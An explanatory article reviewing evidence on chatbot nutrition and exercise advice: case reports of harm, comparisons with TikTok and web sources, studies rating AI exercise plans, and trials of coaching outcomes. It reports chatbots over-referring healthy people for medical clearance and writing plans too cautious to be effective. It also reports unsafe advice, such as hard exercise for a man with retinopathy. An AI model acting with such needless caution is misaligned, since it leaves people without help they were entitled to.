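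What ChatGPT told the man who developed bromide toxicity is unknown. The case report, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, says he switched to bromide "after consultation with ChatGPT", which does not establish that the chatbot told him to eat it. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors could not verify the exchange. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning, but the man may have received a different answer.

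Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so an answer that mentioned this might have been chemically correct. In that case, the mistake would have been failing to find out that he planned to eat it. A dietitian would probably have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride, since people worried about salt are usually advised to cut down on sodium, which sodium bromide also contains.

The San Jose patient who ate only four foods for months came to harm more gradually, over many conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot may have suggested removing another food each time the bloating and stomach pain continued. Dietitians sometimes remove suspect foods for a few weeks to find the cause of such symptoms, but they then bring foods back one at a time. Each of the chatbot's suggestions could have been reasonable on its own, and a test made up of single questions would not have detected the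 problem.

Much about this case is also unknown, including which version of ChatGPT the patient used and whether it ever recommended seeing a doctor. An undiagnosed illness could have caused some of the weight loss. But The Star reported that Shelley Wood, the dietitian who described the case, often sees patients who follow needlessly restrictive diets based on chatbot suggestions.

Case reports like these can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people followed chatbot advice safely. About 20 percent of US adults, more than 50 million people, use chatbots for diet and fitness information. The small number of published cases among so many users could mean that serious harm is very rare, or that doctors seldom ask where a patient's diet came from.

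Published cases also favour the unusual. Doctors wrote about the man with bromism partly because the condition had almost disappeared. They are much less likely to write about someone who feels tired after months on a poor diet, though bad advice may cause that more often. Wood's observation has the opposite bias, since people whose chatbot diets suit them have little reason to visit a dietitian who specialises in digestive problems.

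A clinic could better estimate how often chatbots' diet advice causes harm by asking every new patient whether they had followed such advice, saving the conversation with their consent, and recording any harm. It would still need a comparison group, because people also hurt themselves with diets from books, friends, influencers and websites.

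## Are influencers and websites any better?

Free nutrition advice online is often poor, especially about weight loss and supplements. In a University of Sydney study of TikTok posts from 2023 and 2024, 47 percent of the posts that researchers could check were mostly or completely inaccurate. Chatbots may well do better on average, but no published study appears to have scored chatbots and influencers on the same nutrition questions.

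The comparison matters because many people who ask a chatbot about food would otherwise have searched the web or watched a video, not paid a dietitian.

### Is half of online nutrition information wrong?

*Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information* (Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton, 2023) reviewed 64 studies published between 1996 and 2021. It classed accuracy as poor in 23 of the 47 studies that assessed it (48.9 percent), and quality as poor in 20 of the 41 that assessed it (48.8 percent). The review is the source of the widely repeated claim that about half of online nutrition information is inaccurate, but these percentages are shares of studies, not of information.

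The review counted a study as poor if its authors' overall tone about the information was cautious or unfavourable. A study whose authors found errors on 30 percent of web pages and expressed concern would count as poor, so the share of wrong pages could be well above or below half. *Consistency and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Providing Nutritional Information*, a test of ChatGPT's calorie figures, nevertheless cites the review as showing that almost half of online nutrition information was inaccurate. National Geographic makes a similar mistake, reporting that half of the sites gave low-accuracy information.

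The 64 underlying studies also have weaknesses. Some treated missing information as inaccurate, and only 13 had a low risk of bias. Denniss had a Deakin University scholarship and the team declared no conflicts of interest, so commercial funding is not a problem for the review.

The results by subject are more useful than the overall figure. Accuracy was rated poor in all four studies that checked weight-loss information and all three that checked information on supplements. Denniss and colleagues point out that both are large commercial industries. The type of publisher was a less reliable guide to quality. Government websites had some of the highest quality scores in four studies, but lower scores than other kinds of site in three. Both studies that compared dietitians with nutritionists found the dietitians' information better.

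The reviewers searched for studies in January 2021 and found none that examined TikTok or Instagram. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary websites from before ChatGPT existed.

### The Glasgow bloggers

One of the 64 studies, *Analysing Credibility of UK Social Media Influencers' Weight-Management Blogs* (2020), examined influencers directly. Sabbagh, Boyland and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Liverpool checked nine British bloggers in May and June 2018. Each had verified accounts on at least two social networks and at least 80,000 followers on one.

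A single researcher scored the blogs on 13 yes-or-no questions and converted the answers to a percentage. A registered nutritionist scored highest, at 85 percent, and the next-highest blogger scored 61 percent. A medical doctor scored 46 percent, and the lowest score was 23 percent. Only two of the nine bloggers regularly cited sound evidence.

The team also analysed ten recipes from each blog. Of the 27 breakfasts, 14 exceeded the government's 400-calorie target by more than 10 percent, and one "Healthy English Breakfast" contained 1,062 calories. In recent tests, chatbots' menus erred mostly by providing too few calories.

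Nine blogs, scored by one person, are too few to represent influencers in general. The scoring gave bloggers as much credit for a privacy policy as for a nutrition degree, and only two questions, both about the recipes, tested whether the advice was correct.

### Instagram and TikTok

Denniss later led a study of influential Australian Instagram accounts. According to Deakin University's *Bad influence* (2024), nine out of ten posts were of low quality, and brand accounts, such as those of supplement companies and meal-plan services, did worst on both quality and accuracy. The "nine out of ten" probably includes mediocre posts, because *Quality and accuracy of complementary feeding information on Instagram*, a study of advice on introducing babies to solid food, describes the quality of Australian influencers' posts as low to mediocre. The posts in its own sample were mediocre overall, and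 neither study rated any post excellent.

The Sydney study gives the most detailed results for TikTok. Zeng, Grgurevic and colleagues (2025), in *#WhatIEatinaDay*, identified 1,054 nutrition posts published between September 2023 and March 2024 and picked 250 at random. They compared the claims with Australian dietary guidelines and other reference works. About a fifth of the posts, such as recipes without commentary, made no claim to check. The other 197 divided as follows:

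| Accuracy | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely accurate | 33 | 17% |
| Mostly accurate | 72 | 37% |
| Mostly inaccurate | 45 | 23% |
| Completely inaccurate | 47 | 24% |

The paper's abstract says 36 percent of posts were completely accurate, but the detailed results don't support this. Its discussion also says inaccurate posts attracted significantly more likes and shares, but the analysis found no significant difference.

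Dietitians made only 5 percent of the posts. They had the largest share of completely accurate posts, at 42 percent, but that was only about five posts out of a dozen. Health and wellness influencers made 32 percent of the posts, and a quarter of theirs were completely inaccurate. Among posts about weight loss, 29 percent were completely inaccurate.

The Washington Examiner's *Study finds only 2% of TikTok health and nutrition advice is accurate* reports a much more alarming number. In preliminary findings from an analysis of more than 67,000 videos, an AI system judged 2.1 percent accurate by public health guidelines. MyFitnessPal, the food diary company, carried out the analysis with Dublin City University. The company also commissioned the accompanying survey of users, according to The New Daily's *Australians the most gullible when it comes to dodgy TikTok health advice* (2024).

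MyFitnessPal sells an alternative to free advice on TikTok, so it benefits if people distrust that advice. The figure could still be right, but the Sydney result deserves more weight because people did the scoring and published their criteria. The videos outside the 2.1 percent were not necessarily all wrong, since some may have contained no checkable claims.

### What the scoring tools measure

Researchers use "accuracy" to mean that claims agree with guidelines or scientific literature. "Quality" usually means that the source is open about its authors, evidence and interests. The two are only loosely related. Denniss and colleagues describe two studies that found correlations of 0.25 and 0.18 between them, where 1 would be a perfect match. In another study, almost half of the low-quality websites contained accurate information.

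Most quality tools were designed for pages with an author, and some of their questions make little sense for a chatbot:

| Criterion | What raters look for on a page or post | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with guidelines or research | The result depends on which questions the researchers ask |
| References | Links to the original evidence | Some answers have none, and some cite papers that don't exist |
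| Qualifications | A relevant degree or registration | The answer has no human author |
| Interests | Disclosure of sponsors and products | The maker's commercial interests don't appear in the answer |

One of the most common tools, DISCERN, has 16 questions about written information on treatments, each scored from 1 to 5. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* used it to rate chatbots' answers about knee pain, but cautions that the tool does not establish whether individual statements are true. In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, researchers removed the three questions about sources because chatbots don't routinely give references.

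That change can raise a score considerably. Suppose a web page gets 4 on 13 of the questions and 1 on the three about sources, for an average of 3.4. A chatbot's answer with the same faults would average 4.0 on the shortened version.

Accuracy ratings are not directly comparable either. The Sydney team sampled published posts, while researchers who test chatbots choose the questions, and that choice strongly affects the result. The ratings also don't measure harm. The New Daily lists a raw carrot salad for "rebalancing hormones" among the popular TikTok trends, and eating one does no damage, but an almost entirely accurate answer can still do harm, for example by suggesting seaweed to a vegan as a source of vitamin B12.

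### Tests on the same questions

The closest match in nutrition is a study by Ayres and colleagues, in which raters preferred ChatGPT-4o's answers from September 2024 to answers on dietitians' websites. Those sites included hospital services and a Healthline column, and the researchers excluded any answer they could not confirm was written by a dietitian. If the result is right, ChatGPT should beat ordinary websites by even more. But the study used separate panels of raters, so the size of ChatGPT's lead is uncertain.

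Ludlam-Raine compared ChatGPT with Google in December 2025 and preferred Google's answers on weight loss, ultra-processed food and the immune system. ChatGPT was too optimistic about restrictive diets, while Google advised people with weight-related conditions to consider professional support. However, the Google answers appear to have been AI summaries, so this did not test a chatbot against web pages.

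In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, medical students prepared for a counselling task with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google, a paper or a video. The ChatGPT and Google groups both found reliable information and gave more detailed answers than the other two. The students couldn't always trace ChatGPT's information to a source. They had medical training, which would help them discard bad search results.

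Outside nutrition, the results conflict. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that ChatGPT-4o was more accurate than Google on lupus drugs, with a mean score of 5.83 against 4.75, although the columns in the paper's table appear to be reversed. In *Use of Generative AI for Improving Health Literacy in Reproductive Health*, a specialist found Google's answers about contraception clearer and more accurate than ChatGPT's.

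Some health questions are hard for both search engines and language models. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that search engines did worse on the yes-or-no questions that language models often got wrong. To compare nutrition advice fairly, researchers would collect videos, web pages and chatbot answers on the same questions, convert them all to plain text and have the same raters score them without knowing the source.

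### Products, faces and personal answers

Influencers usually have something to sell, such as a supplement, a meal plan or a sponsor's product. Zeng and colleagues found that, among the TikTok posts to which the criteria applied, 82 percent lacked transparent advertising and 77 percent did not identify possible conflicts of interest.

Influencers also offer themselves as evidence. In the Glasgow study, four of the nine bloggers told stories of using diet to overcome illness, and Sabbagh and colleagues worry that readers may try to cure themselves in the same way. On TikTok, influencers often present their bodies as evidence, though viewers can learn very little about why someone is slim from seeing what they eat for lunch. *Diet culture on TikTok* found that 57 percent of diet-related videos showed body checking, the repeated inspection of one's own body in a mirror or phone camera.

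But when an adviser's identity is visible, viewers can also look up a dietitian's registration, notice a discount code or read critical comments. A chatbot's answer has no visible author and usually no product attached, so it can seem impartial even when it repeats commercial material. In the weight-loss answer that Ludlam-Raine reviewed, Google suggested considering a personalised weight-loss plan "according to the Oviva Group", a company that sells weight-management programmes.

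Chatbots also depend partly on the websites and influencers people compare them with. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) explains that language models can repeat and amplify falsehoods from the material they draw on. Web search can help, but only if it finds good pages. In the 2024 comparison with search engines, small models given search results matched much larger ones, but their performance depended heavily on whether the retrieved passages were correct.

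The biggest structural difference is that a chatbot can respond to the person. Someone with kidney disease who watches a video about high-protein breakfasts gets the same advice as everyone else. If they mention the disease to a chatbot, it can change its answer.

### Is it enough to beat the alternative?

As chair of the British Dietetic Association, Caroline Bovey acknowledged in its *Can AI help you decide what to have for your dinner* that AI could look like a great solution to someone who would otherwise wait for a referral or pay for a private appointment. If that person's realistic alternative is TikTok, a chatbot could help by giving better advice than the videos, even if it were less safe than a dietitian. Requiring it to be as safe as a dietitian could then leave people with the videos' worse advice.

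The main reply is that people may rely more on advice that seems written for them. A viewer knows an influencer hasn't heard their medical history, whereas a chatbot may use their name, weight and test results. The chatbot can also repeat a mistake or build on it over months, as may have happened to the San Jose patient who ended up eating only four foods.

Chatbots could lead more people to follow harmful advice than videos do, even if they give it less often, because more people may rely on them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 percent of videos and 10 percent of chatbot answers contain harmful advice, and that 10 in 100 viewers but 40 in 100 chatbot users follow what they are told. If people are as likely to follow harmful advice as sound advice, 3 in 100 viewers and 4 in 100 chatbot users would follow harmful advice.

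| Per 100 people | Follow harmful advice | Follow sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 3 | 7 |
| Chatbot | 4 | 36 |

The chatbot harms more people, even though its answers are three times as safe. It also helps about five times as many people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the harms are. Helping 29 more people eat well would outweigh a few wasted purchases, but not a case of kidney failure.

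The claim about reliance is plausible but poorly tested. Nearly half of US adults in one survey said they had also acted on influencers' advice. To test the claim, researchers would need to follow similar people who used one source or the other and record what they ate.

The argument that chatbots are better than the likely alternative also depends on who is asking. It is strong for a healthy person who wants to know which beans contain the most protein, because they would probably use a web page otherwise and a small error does little harm. It is much weaker for someone who skips an appointment with their doctor or dietitian because a chatbot has answered. That person would otherwise have received professional care, so giving better advice than TikTok is not enough. A chatbot can't always tell from a single message which kind of user it is answering.

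## How good is AI exercise advice?

Chatbots can write exercise plans that largely follow professional guidelines, especially when the request specifies what to include. They are less reliable for people with a medical condition. When ChatGPT-4o wrote plans for people with diabetes in September 2024, it often left out a medical check-up they needed, and it prescribed hard exercise for a man whose eye disease made it dangerous.

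### Screening before exercise

Most people can start exercising without seeing a doctor, and screening is meant to find those who need to see one first. The most widely used procedure, from the American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM, 2018), bases the decision on whether the person already exercises, whether they have cardiovascular, metabolic or kidney disease or symptoms of it, and how hard they want to exercise.

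| | No disease or symptoms | Known disease, no symptoms | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exercise regularly | Start with light or moderate exercise | See a doctor first | See a doctor first |
| Exercises regularly | Continue | Continue moderate exercise, but get clearance before vigorous exercise | Stop and see a doctor |

In a practice case from ACSM (2020), a man needs medical clearance before exercising because he has type 2 diabetes, a metabolic disease, and hasn't exercised in years. His obesity and his father's fatal heart attack would not be enough on their own, although earlier versions of the procedure counted such risk factors. The American Council on Exercise, which certifies trainers, cites research in which the new procedure sent 41 percent fewer people to a doctor. Needless referrals matter because some people never start exercising if they have to make an appointment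 first.

The PAR-Q+ is a self-completed questionnaire with seven yes-or-no questions about general health. Anyone who answers no to all of them can start exercising, while a yes leads to further questions about the condition. The PAR-Q+ Collaboration (2025) also tells people with a cold or fever to wait, and pregnant women to consult a professional or complete a separate form before becoming more active. A chatbot could easily ask the seven questions before writing a plan.

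### What a plan should contain

Exercise professionals describe a plan by its frequency, intensity, time, type, volume and progression (FITT-VP). Volume is the total amount of exercise, and progression is how the plan gets harder.

The usual targets for exercise volume come from the World Health Organization's 2020 guidelines, which recommend that adults do 150 to 300 minutes of moderate activity a week, or 75 to 150 minutes of vigorous activity, and strengthen their muscles at least twice a week. They also recommend balance exercises for people over 65. These are long-term targets, so a beginner's first week can fall well below them.

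The law rarely requires someone who writes an exercise plan to know any of this. In the UK, anyone may use the title "personal trainer", unlike "dietitian". Many gyms and insurers ask for a certificate, but a trainer who loses one can usually keep working.

### A running plan for someone with chest discomfort

Suppose a 55-year-old man who hasn't exercised for years asks a chatbot for a running plan and mentions occasional chest discomfort. He is inactive and has a possible symptom of heart disease, so under the ACSM rule he needs medical clearance even for light exercise. He would also answer yes to the second question in the PAR-Q+ Collaboration's *The Physical Activity Readiness Questionnaire for Everyone* (2023), which asks about chest pain at rest, in daily life or during activity.

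The discomfort could be indigestion, a strained muscle or angina, in which narrowed arteries can't supply the heart with enough blood when it works harder. Even a slow jog is vigorous exercise for someone this unfit, and sudden vigorous exercise is most dangerous for inactive people. A plan that starts with running could therefore trigger a heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm.

The chatbot should hold back the plan and ask whether he has the discomfort now. If he does, and it lasts more than a few minutes or comes with breathlessness or sweating, he needs an ambulance. Otherwise he should see a doctor soon. If the doctor clears him without special limits, a reasonable plan might look like this:

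| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Four days a week |
| Intensity | Moderate: he can talk but not sing |
| Time | 15 minutes a session |
| Type | Brisk walking, plus two short strength sessions a week |
| Volume | 60 minutes of walking a week |
| Progression | Add five minutes to each walk every two weeks, then introduce one-minute jogs |

After ten weeks he would be walking 160 minutes a week, just above the WHO minimum.

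A 55-year-old man with no disease or symptoms could start walking without seeing a doctor. A chatbot has to ask about symptoms, because sending every 55-year-old for a check-up would protect a man with chest discomfort but make it needlessly harder for a healthy man to start.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

The first studies found that AI exercise advice was sometimes reckless and sometimes too cautious. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published up to June 2025, most of them about OpenAI's GPT models. In an earlier study, Zaleski and colleagues asked ChatGPT, probably GPT-3.5, for exercise advice for 26 groups of patients. Its answers contained only 41 percent of the content the researchers looked for, and 53 percent of the inaccuracies were recommendations to get medical clearance when the guidelines didn't require it.

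Dergaa and colleagues found that GPT-4's plans were often too cautious to be effective. But GPT-4 also suggested heavy deadlifts for people who had previously had a slipped disc in the lower back. Düking and colleagues had ten endurance coaches rate three ChatGPT running plans for an invented runner. The plans were better when the request gave more detail, but even the best one increased training too quickly.

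In a study by Oliveira, 16 experts rated GPT-4's exercise plans for people with past injuries higher than plans by personal trainers.

He and colleagues report safety flaws in 14 of the 24 studies, but their main tables describe a safety concern in only eight, and in two of those the concern was excessive caution. They also say in their abstract that AI plans did worse than human experts' plans in five of six comparisons. According to their results table, only three studies made that comparison, and the human plans did better in all three. The other studies compared AI plans with ordinary PE classes, no programme or a simpler AI system.

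Those three trials measured fitness, strength or jumping ability in 150 people altogether. Two used ChatGPT 3.5. The third used GPT-4, but a personal trainer supervised the comparison group and adjusted their sessions, so the benefit may have come from supervision rather than a better written plan.

### Plans for people with a medical condition

In *ChatGPT-4o-Generated Exercise Plans for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, Akrimi, Schwensfeier and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine plans they had generated on September 16, 2024, for three invented patients. Three members of the research team rated the plans, and nine of their 27 safety ratings were the lowest mark. The most common fault was failing to tell the user to have a medical check-up before starting. The ACSM rule clearly required a check-up for two of the patients, because they did no exercise and had other health problems as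 well as diabetes.

The most dangerous recommendation was high-intensity training for a 65-year-old man with proliferative retinopathy, a disease in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. Hard exercise can cause these vessels to bleed or the retina to detach. ChatGPT had been told about his condition. Some plans also left out blood glucose checks around exercise, which matter for this patient because he takes insulin. But most plans avoided exercises that were unsafe for him.

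*AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 in November 2025 on three invented patients. One had diabetes and obesity, one had knee arthritis and a risk of falling, and one was recovering from bowel cancer surgery. Three experts rated the plans, which averaged 3.69 out of 5 for safety when the request was minimal. The average rose to 4.07 when the request mentioned exercise guidelines and the patient's restrictions, but returned to 3.69 with an even more detailed template. The experts disagreed so much about individual plans that these differences may mean little.

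The highest scores come from a test using five invented heart patients. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*, Perrero, Gardalini and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 in March 2026 for a 30-day programme for each patient. Two specialists gave the programmes average scores of 5.0 out of 5 for safety and 4.5 for following guidelines. The plan for a man two weeks after a heart attack started with 10 to 15 minutes of very light exercise, and the plan for a woman with heart failure included daily weighing, which can reveal fluid build-up.

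The request included instructions to put safety first, specify the intensity and increase the exercise gradually, which made DeepSeek's task much easier. Patients rarely write requests like that. The paper also reports scores such as 4.2 and 4.7 without explanation, although averaging two whole-number ratings can only give whole or half points.

Pregnancy seems to be a gap in the research. None of the 24 studies in the review by He and colleagues focused on it, and the newer tests included no pregnant patients.

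### Intensity, progression and caution

Intensity is one of the details chatbots most often leave vague. "Run at a comfortable pace" is little help to a beginner, who may run too hard without realising it. Several of ChatGPT-4o's exercise plans for people with diabetes gave no target heart rate and no guidance on how close to exhaustion users should get when lifting weights. Some also included bodyweight exercises too complex for beginners.

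For *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions*, Feng and Wang (2026) gave four models 30 invented profiles in April 2025, nine of them describing healthy people. Three specialists scored each FITT-VP element of the resulting prescriptions out of 10.

| Model | Intensity | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 8.1 | 50.2 |
| Grok-3 | 7.7 | 47.4 |
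| GPT-4o | Not stated | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.6 | 40.3 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 also planned long-term progression poorly. The request named all six elements, so a user who simply asks for "a workout plan" may get a less complete one. Feng and Wang did not compare the AI plans with plans written by human trainers, so nobody knows whether a typical trainer would score above or below 50.

The raters in Feng and Wang's study agreed closely, unlike those who assessed Gemini's plans for Choi and colleagues. Feng and Wang gave their raters detailed criteria for each mark. They also tested four quite different models, and raters agree more easily when some plans are clearly better than others.

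*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, April 2026) suggests that newer models rarely omit safety advice altogether. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 20 plans for each of six invented people. All 360 plans mentioned exercises to avoid, and at least 94 percent of each model's plans included warnings. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also checked the plans, and it checked only whether such advice was present, so a plan could pass with a warning that was wrong for the person.

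For the four people with medical conditions, most plans began with light aerobic exercise. GPT-4.1 typically prescribed three sessions a week of 15 to 20 minutes. That is sensible for a frail patient's first month, but too little if the plan never progresses. Lee did not rate progression. Gemini's plans were vaguer. The intensity of strength exercise could not be classified in about a third of its plans for these patients, including 17 of the 20 plans for one patient.

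All three models mostly recommended moderate exercise to healthy users, in line with the WHO guidelines. Chatbots may do worse on questions about improving performance, which was among the weakest subjects in the BMJ Open audit of February 2025.

A trainer in the room can see someone squatting with a rounded back and correct it, while a text chatbot depends on the user's description.

### Google's fitness models

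Google has tested its own model against human experts. In *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*, Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a Gemini model to interpret data from wearable devices. The model answered 88 percent of multiple-choice fitness questions correctly, compared with 71 percent for the experts.

*Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. The 99 questions came from a textbook for strength and conditioning coaches, and the experts were five athletic trainers, a US profession that mainly prevents and treats sports injuries. Coaches who had studied for that exam might have done better. The ordinary Gemini Ultra 1.0 also scored 88 percent, so the adaptation made no difference to this result.

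The team also compared advice written by the model with advice written by experts, both based on 30 days of a person's sleep, heart rate and training data. Other experts rated the two about equally, though the humans were better at interpreting training load. The task was to judge whether someone was ready to exercise that day, which is much narrower than writing a training plan.

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, Nature, October 2026) describes a more ambitious system from Google researchers that combines three Gemini 2 programs, one each for data analysis, medical knowledge and coaching. Three health experts ranked it above two other AI systems in 67 percent of conversations, and 47 percent of the 45 users ranked it first. The study did not compare it with human coaches or test whether users became fitter. In a separate safety review, experts judged that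 15 percent of the medical knowledge program's health summaries could cause mild harm and 2 percent moderate or severe harm.

### AI coaches sold with wearables

The coach that customers get is different from these research systems. In 2026 Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, which has a Gemini-based coach. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* says the company consulted a panel of health experts, professional fitness coaches and thousands of users. These consultations don't show how good the coach's training plans are.

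Customers' accounts are mostly unflattering. In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) collected complaints about the coach's fitness advice. By late November, *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reported that even loyal users disliked the coach. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) thought the app had improved but its AI remembered too much. These complaints can't show how often the coach gives bad advice. Independent researchers could test the advice by giving the coach and human trainers the same users' data and having experts rate both sets of plans without knowing who wrote them.

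### When training outruns food

A training plan and a diet can each be reasonable and still be harmful together. Energy availability is the energy left for the rest of the body after exercise:

energy availability = (calories eaten − calories used in exercise) ÷ kilograms of fat-free mass

Researchers often treat energy availability, the calories eaten minus those burned in exercise, as low when it is below 30 calories a day per kilogram of fat-free mass (everything in the body except fat). This threshold is based largely on short experiments with young women. It varies between people and is less certain for men.

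Suppose a woman weighs 60 kg, of which 45 kg is fat-free mass. She asks one chatbot for a half-marathon plan and another for a weight-loss diet:

| | Calories eaten | Calories used in exercise | Energy availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,200 | 300 | 42 |
| Training plan only | 2,200 | 700 | 33 |
| Diet only | 1,800 | 300 | 33 |
| Both | 1,800 | 700 | 24 |

She stays above 30 with either change alone, but falls well below it with both. If the menus also fell 289 calories short of their target, as ChatGPT's 2,000-calorie menus typically did in May 2026, she would have 18.

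When the body is short of energy for weeks or months, it cuts back on functions it can postpone. Periods may stop, bones weaken and stress fractures become more likely. Men can also have low testosterone and lose bone. Body weight is an unreliable warning sign because the body may use less energy and hold its weight steady. The shortage can be accidental or come from an eating disorder or compulsive exercise.

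A dietitian or trainer who sees missed periods, repeated injuries or unusual fatigue should ask about both food and training, and refer the client to a doctor. A chatbot could do the same if it asked about meals before increasing someone's training and about training before cutting their calories. The studies by Akrimi, Choi, Feng and Wang, and Lee rated exercise plans without considering diet, so they could not have detected a plan that was safe only for someone who ate more.

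## Does the advice change what people eat and how healthy they are?

Counselling by dietitians modestly improves weight, blood pressure and blood sugar. In a randomised trial published in 2025, adults with prediabetes did about as well with an automated app as with human coaches, but the app was not a general chatbot. No published trial appears to have tested whether people who take diet advice from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude end up healthier than people who see a dietitian or get no counselling.

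Most studies of chatbots assess only the quality of the text. In *ChatGPT-4o and 4o1 Preview as Dietary Support Tools*, Talay, Lagesen and colleagues (2025) worked with an online obesity service that prescribes weight-loss drugs. In November 2024, they asked two ChatGPT models and two of the service's dietitians ten questions based on what its patients ask. Four other dietitians rated the answers without knowing their source, and neither dietitian who answered scored significantly higher than either model on any question. No patient followed the advice, so the study can't show whether anyone would have lost weight.

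### What dietitians achieve

*The Effectiveness of Medical Nutrition Therapy in Prevention and Treatment* (Moloney, Rozga and colleagues, 2026), a position paper of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, summarises 25 systematic reviews that compared medical nutrition therapy from a dietitian with standard care or no nutrition therapy. The table gives some of the main results. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, and HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months.

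| Condition | Difference with a dietitian | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight or obesity | 4.0 percent more of body weight lost | High |
| Prediabetes | 3.2 kg more lost; fasting glucose 5.0 mg/dL lower | Moderate |
| High or raised blood pressure | Systolic pressure 3.6 mmHg lower | Moderate |
| Chronic kidney disease | Systolic pressure 6.7 mmHg lower | Moderate |
| Type 2 diabetes | HbA1c down by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points at three months | High |

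The weight result is less certain than its rating suggests. It comes from one review, and three other reviews of people with overweight or obesity reported losses of 1.0, 1.3 and 9.2 kg. Moloney and colleagues lower the certainty to moderate for both obesity and type 2 diabetes when they combine the evidence for each condition.

One review found a 66 percent lower risk of stroke in people with high or raised blood pressure. That is hard to believe, because lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg usually cuts stroke risk by only about a quarter, and these patients' pressure fell by less than 4 mmHg. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range of 19 to 86 percent.

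The evidence is weaker for some of the patients who most need help. For eating disorders, it is low-certainty and the effect on weight is unclear. In people with prediabetes, weight and blood sugar improved, but low-certainty evidence showed no effect on how many developed diabetes.

The Academy represents dietitians, all four authors are dietitians, and the paper's stated aims include advocating better access to their services. Academy staff also graded the certainty of the evidence where the original reviewers had not. Anyone can still check most of the numbers, because they come from published meta-analyses. But the comparison with standard care favours dietitians because their clients usually get more attention as well as better advice, so it can't show that a dietitian does better than another attentive coach.

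Results in ordinary practice may be smaller. *The Impacts of a Primary Care-Based Dietitian Health Coaching Intervention* (2026) followed 364 adults coached by dietitians in US primary care. They lost an average of 1.07 kg over six months, and those with more visits lost more. The study had no comparison group, and more motivated patients may have kept more appointments.

### A trial of language-model coaching

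Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of language models in nutrition. The basic version was a rule-based program that read people's MyFitnessPal food diaries and sent them summaries. In May and June 2024, 26 people used it for seven weeks. Another 27 used a version in which Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, reworded the messages. A third group of 28 received the reworded messages and counselling from a copy of the model trained on expert-approved replies. If a user wrote that stress made them overeat, the model would restate the problem, offer comfort and suggest something like breathing exercises.

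Before the trial, readers had preferred about 65 percent of the reworded messages to the originals, but the preferred wording had no clear effect on diet. The group with counselling missed its calorie goals by an average of 26.7 percent in the first week and 23.4 percent in the last. The group with the basic program missed its goals by 22.0 and 21.3 percent, and the difference between the groups' progress could easily be due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between the groups on calories and nutrients, only one was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

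Emotional wellbeing didn't differ significantly either. People with counselling opened the program on more days than those with the basic version, but the program also sent them a prompt every Friday to try the counselling. The number of messages fell by about half or more in all three groups.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Llama 3 8B was much weaker than today's leading chatbots. The counselling model also had no access to the food diary, so its suggestions were often generic. Users wanted meal ideas, which the researchers had excluded for safety reasons. A current model with access to the diary might do better, but this would need testing.

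### Reviews of earlier conversational programs

Programs from before ChatGPT appear to have done better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh, Olds and colleagues, 2023) covered 19 trials with 3,567 participants. It estimated small to moderate gains of 735 steps and one serving of fruit and vegetables a day.

Only seven of the 19 trials used AI, and many of the other programs followed scripts. The fruit and vegetable result comes from just 289 people in four studies, and eating more of them doesn't show that the rest of the diet improved. The reviewers rated 14 trials as weak. Five had no comparison group, so some participants might have improved anyway because they had just decided to change their habits. In the randomised trials alone, the increase in steps narrowly missed statistical significance. Singh and colleagues still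 gave these programs their top recommendation grade for both activity and diet, which seems too generous.

Stricter reviews have been less encouraging. In *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) included only randomised trials of programs that let users write or speak freely. They found seven, all from 2013 to 2022. The programs helped adults stop smoking, but the trials found inconsistent effects on diet and physical activity in adults and no effect in children. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials in adolescents and young adults, the average effect on health behaviour was 0.11 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small.

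### Trials with generative AI

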